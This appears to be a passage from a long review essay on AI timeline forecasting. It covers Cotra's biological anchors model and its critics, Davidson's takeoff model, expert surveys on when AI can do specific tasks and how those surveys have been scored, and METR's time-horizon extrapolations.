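Alexander took the comparison from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who checked the older assumptions against Epoch AI's later estimates, made with data from 2020 to 2025. By those estimates, the computing used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, allowing for rounding. Alexander says that Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year.

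At a growth rate of *g* per year, twelve orders of magnitude take

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g} \text{ years}.$$

The upper part of the medium-horizon range is about twelve orders of magnitude above the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP used to train GPT-3. Counting from 2020, training compute would reach it in 22 years (2042) if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 12 years (2032) if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

The expected rate of 3.6 may be a mistake. It equals the measured growth in physical computing, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply a lower rate. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.41-fold a year, price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years grows 1.32-fold, and algorithms add a factor of 1.26 to 1.41. Together these give growth of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years, until 2050, which is much closer to what the report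 predicted. The forecast was therefore probably further off on growth than the review suggests.

Algorithms account for most of the error in Cotra's forecast. Cotra assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimates that they became 200% more efficient each year. Cotra wrote in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

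The assumption came mostly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They stopped training each one when it matched AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet. At that rate, the computing needed halved every 16 months, which is a 68% gain in efficiency a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at an image benchmark but nobody can yet measure how much computing they would need to train a transformative model.

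On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for just under a third of the difference between 30% and 200%, and the rest comes from the underlying data. By 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy target, and Alexander says later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Similarly, in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with small language models, the transformer's advantage over the older design grew with the amount of computing. An efficiency gain measured at the level of an old model is therefore weak evidence about gains at the frontier.

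This is also a reason for caution about the new figure. Algorithmic progress, unlike the number of chips, has no standard unit, and a rate of 3.0 at today's frontier may not hold at the scale of the next decade.

### Where the measured rate leads

If it does hold, effective compute grows from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020 by a factor of 10.7 each year. It passes the lifetime anchor in about 2025, the short-horizon anchor in about 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031. The 2031 run would use roughly 10<sup>29</sup> physical FLOP, with better algorithms supplying the rest of the effective compute. At the prices Cotra assumed, the run would cost around $70 billion, well under her limit of 1% of GDP.

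The lifetime anchor has therefore been tested, at least at its median, and transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2025. This hardly weakens the forecast, because the lifetime anchor had only 5% of the weight and the anchors with most of the weight have not been tested.

Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is wrong. He cites measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which showed by early 2026 that AI could complete many tasks that take people hours. He reasons that AI could already do most tasks that take seconds and was not yet AGI. But the length of the tasks a trained system can complete is different from the length of the examples it needed in training. The short-horizon anchor is a claim about a brain-sized network trained with about 10<sup>32</sup> effective FLOP. On the measured trend, developers in early 2026 had reached about a thousandth of that.

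### A complicated model with a few important inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist had complained years earlier that the model's complexity was misleading. By Alexander's account, nostalgebraist argued that the model rested on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. If prices fall for enough decades, even rerunning evolution becomes affordable, so the choice of anchor only changes the decade in the forecast. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the algorithmic forecast came from a single paper on image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

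The aside about algorithms mattered more than the main complaint about prices, which changed roughly as Cotra expected. The algorithmic estimate put the result off by a decade or two.

Cotra published a spreadsheet so that readers could change the inputs, and Alexander tried it in 2022. He sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 1.5 years, slowed the fall in prices to a halving every 3.5 years, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth and changed the weights on the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But he had made them all at once, and some partly offset each other, which hid the effect of faster algorithmic progress, the one change in the right direction.

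Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, identified the technical fault in Cotra's model, which put wide probability distributions on the computing required but used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Those rates needed distributions at least as wide, because an error in a rate compounds every year, while an error in the requirement shifts the date by a fixed number of years. With wide distributions on the rates, the model would have given more than a 10% chance to dates that now look typical.

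### Is the brain the right thing to measure?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objected to the comparison with the brain itself, not just to the choice of inputs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. They also use computing in different ways, and comparing their computing seems more sensible only because we know less about those differences.

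Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The moon travels through space, so the scientist extrapolates the growth of ocean liners to the date when they will be as big as the moon and, with a little fudging, arrives at 2052.

The analogy is a bit unfair to Cotra, because more computing can substitute for knowledge, whereas a bigger ship gets nobody closer to space. With an absurdly large computer, someone with no idea how to play Go well could search every possible game. On this view, learning how intelligence works means learning to get the same results with less computing, which a forecaster can count as algorithmic progress.

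Yudkowsky did not accept that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could cover this. He tested Cotra's rate, at which computing requirements halve every two to three years, against past systems. At that rate, methods from before 2017 should be able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with only about twice the computing. Methods from 2006 should be able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo. He thought both were plainly false, because new methods do things that no reasonable amount of computing could get out of the old ones.

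This was the best argument in the essay, and it challenged the estimate that later proved wrong. Mark Xu suggested why in reply to a similar challenge from Vanessa Kosoy, in the comments that Alexander collected. Each algorithm improves with more computing up to some point, after which more computing helps very little. New algorithms mainly raise that point. They may reduce the computing needed for the old level of performance by only a factor of ten, but the older method cannot compete at the new level.

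Chess has the same asymmetry. Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern software would have let a team win in 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by well over a factor of 1,000. Hardware therefore matters more for winning in 1995, but software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs play hardly any better on a modern machine.

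Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing on different grounds. He agreed that research labor and time matter too, but said that the computing used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the workforce by only a few. He also argued that more computing leads to better algorithms because researchers can run more experiments. He concluded that forecasters should put most of their effort into modeling computing, since it changes more than the other inputs. Measured rates since 2020 narrowly support him. On a logarithmic scale, physical computing contributed 54% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms 46%. If much of the algorithmic progress itself came from having more computing for experiments, as Shulman argued, computing's total contribution was larger than 54%.

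### An upper limit instead of a date

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answered for Open Philanthropy that Yudkowsky was criticizing an assumption Cotra had not made, that developers would use the brute-force method in her calculation. He said she argued instead that once that method becomes affordable, somebody will build transformative AI with it or in some cheaper way, which gives a "soft upper bound" on the date.

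Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* contrasts Cotra's report with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra left out factors that were almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of setting up the training tasks. Karnofsky therefore used the report to set rough limits on reasonable opinion. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He could not sympathize with anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%.

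Yudkowsky also argued that the upper bound holds only if the brute-force method works at all, which he doubted. He mostly suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", at about what people might expect from GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design would probably work with enough computing and a few decades of innovation. He also declined to bet that a new approach would replace deep learning by 2040.

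So far, Karnofsky has been right about the method. Language models kept improving well past GPT-4, and no new approach has displaced deep learning. The closest thing to a new approach came in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Alexander considers that change too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

But Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. He argued that knowledge of how to build AI only accumulates, so an estimate based on today's methods will usually be too high. His example of a modest improvement that might matter was the mixture of experts, in which a model consists of many smaller networks and uses only some of them at a time. He didn't expect it to succeed, but it has since become a common design for large language models. He also said that even a small shift of this kind would invalidate Cotra's calculation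 if it halved the computing needed in less than two years. At a gain of 3.0-fold a year, the computing needed halves in under eight months.

His case for early dates also did not require a new approach. He argued that either deep learning would lead to transformative AI quickly, or researchers would find something better long before 2050. Alexander thinks the first is happening.

The upper bound of 2060 has not been contradicted, but it is not very useful. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, the bound will have been correct, but anyone who planned for 2060 will be unprepared. Karnofsky's limits on reasonable opinion have held up less well, because a chance above 50% by 2036 is now an ordinary view among people who follow the field.

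Yudkowsky also mocked the report's median date, which was 32 years away, by citing "Platt's law", which holds that people always predict strong AI about thirty years after the forecast. Matthew Barnett checked this against AI Impacts' collection of past predictions. A simple trend line fitted the law badly, but after he dropped every prediction beyond 2100, the typical forecast was 25 years out. Even if the pattern is real, we can't use it to tell which forecasts are wrong, and somebody who said "thirty years" in 2000 may turn out to be right.

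### When AI does some of the research

In Cotra's model, AI does not affect the speed of AI research until transformative AI arrives. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, removed this simplification in a 2023 report on how fast AI might go from useful to transformative.

Davidson replaced the single threshold with a scale. In his model, AI can do a larger share of work tasks, weighted by economic value, as effective compute grows. In his central estimate, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and reaching 100% takes another four.

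Davidson's model then runs in a loop. AI that can do some research tasks helps human researchers design better chips and algorithms. These raise effective compute, so the next AI system can do a larger share of the research. Each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, which makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. Investment also speeds up the loop, because once AI can do about a fifth of tasks, investors anticipate further progress and spend as much as they can.

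At 2.5-fold growth a year, the last four orders of magnitude would take ten years. Davidson expected the loop to shorten this to about three years, with clearly superhuman AI following within another year. The loop affected the date of full automation less, because it does little until AI can already do a good deal of research. According to Alexander, Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

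The model has no delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work. In the model, investment also grows at a set rate, whereas companies base their spending on expected profits. Davidson considered this treatment of investment a significant weakness. Two later models that combine computing trends with measured abilities, GATE and the AI Futures Model, contain similar loops.

Self-improvement can't explain why progress since 2020 was faster than Cotra forecast, because AI contributed little to research for most of that time. Davidson's model also used Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress would be slow. Alexander reports that when Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model predicted AGI in 2030.

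Crox changed both the growth rates and the estimate of the computing required. The new growth rates alone moved full automation from about 2040, the date in the online version of Davidson's model, to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from lowering the computing estimate to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, from 10<sup>36</sup> in the original. To get the new estimate, Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, worked out roughly how much effective compute had gone into them, and used Davidson's scale to calculate how much more it would take to reach 100%. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data.

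### How much is left of brain parity

Cotra kept the brain's speed as an input, and it affects every anchor except evolution. Those anchors have 80% of the weight. But the brain's speed affects the date much less than in the older forecasts. In a forecast based only on falling prices, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date of parity by about six years. In a training forecast, a tenfold higher estimate also implies a larger network that needs more examples, so the computing requirement might rise a hundredfold. With training computation growing 10.7-fold a year, developers would meet the higher requirement about two years later.

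The same arithmetic applies to the dispute over anchors. Alexander found that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changed the forecast. Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Going from one end to the other would move the date by about eight years if the training requirement rises a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in the brain estimate. Cotra's error on growth rates moved the date by nearly twenty years.

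Crox's version goes a step further and stops using the brain to set the target. Instead, it bases the target on what current AI systems can do, how much computing went into them, and a guess about how much harder the remaining tasks are. It still uses hardware trends to estimate the speed of progress.

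## Expert predictions about specific tasks

A forecaster can also leave out computing hardware, list tasks that machines cannot yet do, and ask experts when machines will be able to do each one. If the list is varied enough, the predicted dates suggest how near broad automation is. Predictions about the easier tasks can also be tested long before the others, and if they prove accurate, that is some reason to trust the rest.

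Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known surveys of this kind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reported the first, from 2016. Grace's team wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 researchers replied. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest results came out in September 2026, almost two years after the 1,580 respondents had answered, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Only 10% of those invited had replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which Grace's team recruits.

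### How the questions work

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which each of 2,778 respondents estimated when four out of 39 tasks would become *feasible*. Each task received about 250 estimates. A task was feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to.

Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance that the task would be feasible would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

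People who named years put the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, although the two wordings should produce the same dates. The team does not know which wording produces better forecasts, so it weights them equally.

The next table lists some of the median dates. In 2023 only six tasks had medians more than ten years away, so the table gives 2033 as the latest possible date for the others.

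| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | 2033 at the latest |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2033 at the latest |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2031 | 2035 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2033 at the latest |
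| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | Not asked | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | Not asked | 2042 |
| Prove new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals | 2060 | 2045 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 |

### From separate tasks to all of them

Grace's team also asked about all human work, in two ways. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor is reached when they can do the same for every *occupation*. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. In every survey, the two predicted dates have been more than fifty years apart, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

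| Survey | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why forecasts for HLMI and full automation differ. Respondents may have been thinking about adoption despite the instructions, or may have considered physical work only when the question was about jobs. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents also had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and name one they expected to be among the last.

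One of those four jobs was AI researcher. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Europe put its automation 80 years away, those from Asia 109 years and those from North America 124. Yet the survey's median for machines that can do *every* task was 45 years. The gap appears even when people think about a single job they know well, so the difficulty of automating the last few jobs can't fully explain it.

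A job can involve much more than the task outsiders associate with it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that machines would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (2026) quotes an interview in which Hinton says he underestimated how many more scans hospitals would order and based his view of the whole profession on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. About a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have US federal approval, but there are still plenty of radiologists.

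The chance that a whole job can be automated by a given date can also be much lower than the chance for each of its tasks. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, and each has an even chance of being automatable by 2040. If the tasks depend on 20 unrelated advances, the chance that machines can do all of them by then is 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. If they all depend on the same advance, it is 50%. The dates predicted for the separate tasks do not show which case is closer to the truth.

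The respondents don't seem to have based their overall forecasts on their forecasts for individual tasks. In 2023 they expected HLMI three years before a machine could solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In the 2024 survey the difference was about twelve years. This is not quite a contradiction, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still be unable to solve a problem that none of them has solved. But the changes between surveys look wrong too. From 2022 to 2023, the dates for the 32 tasks that were in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, while HLMI moved 13 years earlier and full automation moved 48 years earlier. Respondents evidently have separate intuitions about individual tasks and overall automation, so accurate task dates don't add much support to a survey's HLMI date.

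### How the task predictions have fared

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the 32 task predictions from 2016 after six and a half years. He used the Brier score, the average squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the respondents gave to task *i*, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if machines could do the task by then and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

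Levermore judged that machines had managed 10 of the 32 tasks, and the respondents' probabilities implied about nine. The respondents scored 0.19, where lower is better. Their score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if they had put every date one and a half times as far away or only two-thirds as far, so they had the overall pace about right. They were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22, which is not much worse. In Levermore's view, text generation and coding had progressed faster than the respondents expected, and game playing and robotics slower.

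A check this early can't show that a predicted date is much too late. In 2023, a prediction that machines would match the best Putnam entrants in 2050 looked fine because they hadn't done it yet, and it would have looked fine even if they had been a month away from doing it. Levermore himself warned that accuracy on the short-term questions might not carry over to the long-term ones.

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, where the best human score was 90. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Less than two years earlier, in December 2024, survey respondents had predicted such a solution in about 2054, four years later than respondents in 2023 had predicted.

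| Task | Median date | When machines did it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 (2016 survey) | 2025 | About 24 years too late |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023 survey) | September 2026 | About 24 years too late |
| The same | 2054 (2024 survey) | September 2026 | About 28 years too late |

These are the most extreme misses, so they are a poor basis for rescaling the other predictions. The 2024 respondents predicted about 29 years for a task that took 21 months. Shortening their 18-year estimate for HLMI by the same factor would have put HLMI in early 2026, and it did not arrive then.

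Professional forecasters did no better on mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a standing panel of experts, gave a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost all of them had predicted slower progress than occurred. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

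Superforecasters also predicted later dates than experts in an earlier tournament, the XPT. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, its superforecasters put advanced AI in 2060 and its experts in 2046. The organizers could not wait decades to pay out prizes, so they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will answer. This encourages participants to be careful, but also to stay close to conventional opinion.

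Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but models still improved faster than he predicted. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, he predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models passed 50% a year before that.

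One of Todd's mistakes was to think in percentage points. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. It helps to look instead at the odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. Todd's two FrontierMath forecasts imply that the odds would rise from 0.47 to 32, or 69-fold, in four years. They actually rose from 0.67 to about 16 in nine months, an increase that would have taken three years at the pace he expected.

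Todd's other mistake was that he often forecast halfway between the old pace of progress and the faster pace that began in 2024, since nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Cotra did something similar in January 2026, when she forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, and she set her median slightly higher, at 24. After a February model reached an estimated 12 hours, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative, and guessed that the year-end figure would pass 100 hours.

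Splitting the difference was not obviously unreasonable at the time. Todd's 18 months were a single stretch of fast progress. Everyone who expected slower progress was wrong on many questions at once, so the period provides far fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. Sarma and colleagues point out that the whole field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

Accuracy on near-term tasks is also weak evidence of who is right about when transformative AI will arrive. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. Todd notes that most forecasters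 made errors about benchmarks but correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

### Listing what is missing

Muehlhauser described a more modest use of task lists, which he called path-specific forecasting. The forecaster lists the abilities that HLMI needs and current systems lack, then estimates the shortest time in which researchers could supply them. If they can work on all of them in parallel, the earliest possible date is set by the slowest:

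$$T_{\min} = \max(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n),$$

where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the shortest time needed for ability *i*. Someone might say, for instance, that HLMI needs long-term memory, planning at several levels and a way to combine logic with statistical learning, that nobody is close to any of these, and that it must therefore be at least 20 years away. Or someone who thinks video games are a good test might note that the most general system of 2016 could not beat every game on the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, and allow at least 15 years for the PlayStation 3.

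Muehlhauser hadn't seen anyone estimate these times with much more than gut feeling. Still, he confidently predicted in 2016, partly because of such reasoning, that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. He was right, since no machine can yet do 95% of human occupations.

Leaving an obstacle off the list doesn't invalidate the lower bound, because a forgotten obstacle can only make the true date later. The bound fails if the obstacle with the longest estimate is overcome sooner than the forecaster thought possible, as other obstacles have been. In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, five years before the median date in the 2016 survey.

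ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme case. The ARC Prize Foundation launched this test in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A forecaster in March might well have listed learning an unfamiliar environment from scratch as an ability that AI lacked and would need years to acquire.

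The S-shaped curve explains part of the surprise. Near the bottom, a system can improve a great deal while its score hardly moves, so a task may seem out of reach shortly before AI can do it. AI can also master several tasks at around the same time if the same thing was holding it back on all of them. Respondents in the 2023 survey thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have held back AI more than halving any of four other inputs, such as research effort or funding, though they considered all five important. Cheaper computing helps with many abilities at once, so a forecaster who assumes that each ability needs its own research program will overestimate how long AI will lack them.

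By February 2026, Cotra's list of obstacles to automating AI research was getting short. She still thought AI systems lacked research judgment and creativity, and gave only a 10% chance of full automation that year, but she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out. Nobody knows how to measure most of the items left on such lists, so it is hard to say how long they will take at a minimum.

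### Chess and the problem of narrow methods

An old objection to all forecasts from tasks is that a machine's success at a task is poor evidence of general intelligence if the task has a shortcut. People need broad abilities to become good at games such as chess, and it was natural to assume that machines would too. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later by searching through an enormous number of possible moves, and it could do nothing else. Agent57 was more general, but its developers still trained a separate network for each game.

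The usual reply is that a long and varied list of tasks leaves little room for shortcuts, but this holds only if a single system does them all and has not practiced on the test. If half of all tasks have a shortcut, independently of each other, the chance that ten tasks all have one is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand. Given enough time, however, developers can build ten specialized programs, and a survey that asks only when each task will be feasible would count them all. Sarma and colleagues also report that for many widely used benchmarks, test questions have leaked into models' training data.

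In a 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked separately about a collection of specialized systems and a single broadly capable system. For 90% of paid tasks, the median forecast was 25 years for the collection and 32.5 years for the single system. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years. The respondents apparently thought that specialized systems could do most tasks sooner, but that covering nearly all of them would take about as long either way. This is only opinion, but it fits the reply.

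Mathematics in 2026 is better evidence. AI solved a Millennium problem in the same month that models reached 94% on FrontierMath, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Such a gap would have fit the chess objection, with models learning to pass the test without becoming able to do research. But the skill carried over to problems whose answers could not have been in the training data, because they did not exist yet. GPT-6.2 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is similar evidence, since Astra is a general-purpose model rather than a game-playing program.

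The strength of the objection also depends on which outcome the forecaster cares about. It is a strong objection to using chess or Atari as a sign of human-level AI. Grace's respondents also expected AI to be able to build a website that can take payments by 2028, and here the objection is weak, because a machine that builds one by some narrow trick has still done the work, and AI can be transformative without being generally intelligent.

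So far, the range of tasks AI can do is mostly limited to work that people do on a computer. A model's ability to prove theorems and write software is little evidence of whether it could wire a house, and robotics was already behind the experts' predictions when Levermore checked them. Physical work makes up a large part of the economy, so AI could complete nearly every task on a list drawn mainly from mathematics and programming and still be unable to do a large share of human work.

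## Extrapolating measured performance on tasks

AI either reaches a milestone such as wiring a house or doesn't, so a list of milestones gives little idea of how close it is to the next one. Test scores rise more gradually, but no single test stays useful for long. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, AI systems soon get nearly everything right on a given test, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can plot both sets of scores on one chart. Someone following speech recognition in 2013 might have predicted its scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension scores would rise quickly after 2016.

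METR, the AI evaluation organization, puts all tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. An AI system's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. Forecasters can plot each new system's time horizon and extend the trend, much as hardware forecasters do with chip prices.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer 30 seconds or less, such as picking the right kind of file from four file names. Another 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) or writing a program that converts data between formats (56 minutes). The last seven were machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight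 hours.

The researchers first timed skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks they had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves.

They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

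$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With a β of 0.86, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

Finally, the researchers plotted each system's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). On a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

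METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, although people often take it for the length of time an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than a person would. Stringing small tasks together does not make a longer one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

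### What happened when METR changed the tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either set. But for systems released since 2023 it was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, and for those released since 2024 it was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones.

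The new tasks lowered the measured time horizons of early systems and raised those of later ones. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. METR thought the new set was better overall but admitted that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. The measured rate of recent progress therefore depends partly on which tasks passed METR's quality checks.

The measured growth rate may also depend on the length of the tasks AI is starting to master. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.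 Leading systems moved through the easier range between GPT-4's release in 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speedup since 2023 may come from the scale rather than from faster progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

Errors in the human timings seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for the small number of attempts at each task, the people who failed and the tasks with only estimated times. Every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them all by a factor of 2.3. It remains untested whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they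 should and the estimated doubling time wrong.

### From 12 hours to a month

If horizons keep doubling every *d* days, the wait for a horizon of *H*, starting from *h*, is

$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right) \text{ days}.$$

The model that led Cotra to revise her forecast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had counted a month of work as 167 hours, which is

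$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{12}\right) \approx 3.8 \text{ doublings}$$

away. At 131 days per doubling, that takes about 500 days, until the summer of 2027. At 196 days it takes about 750, until early 2028. The 2025 paper had extrapolated to a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. These dates are earlier because progress beat the old trend. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a doubling time of 207 days implied a horizon of only about five hours by February 2026.

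However, the starting point is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The one-month horizon was due in August 2026 if we start from 66 hours and use the faster rate, and is due in October 2028 if we start from 5.3 hours and use the slower rate.

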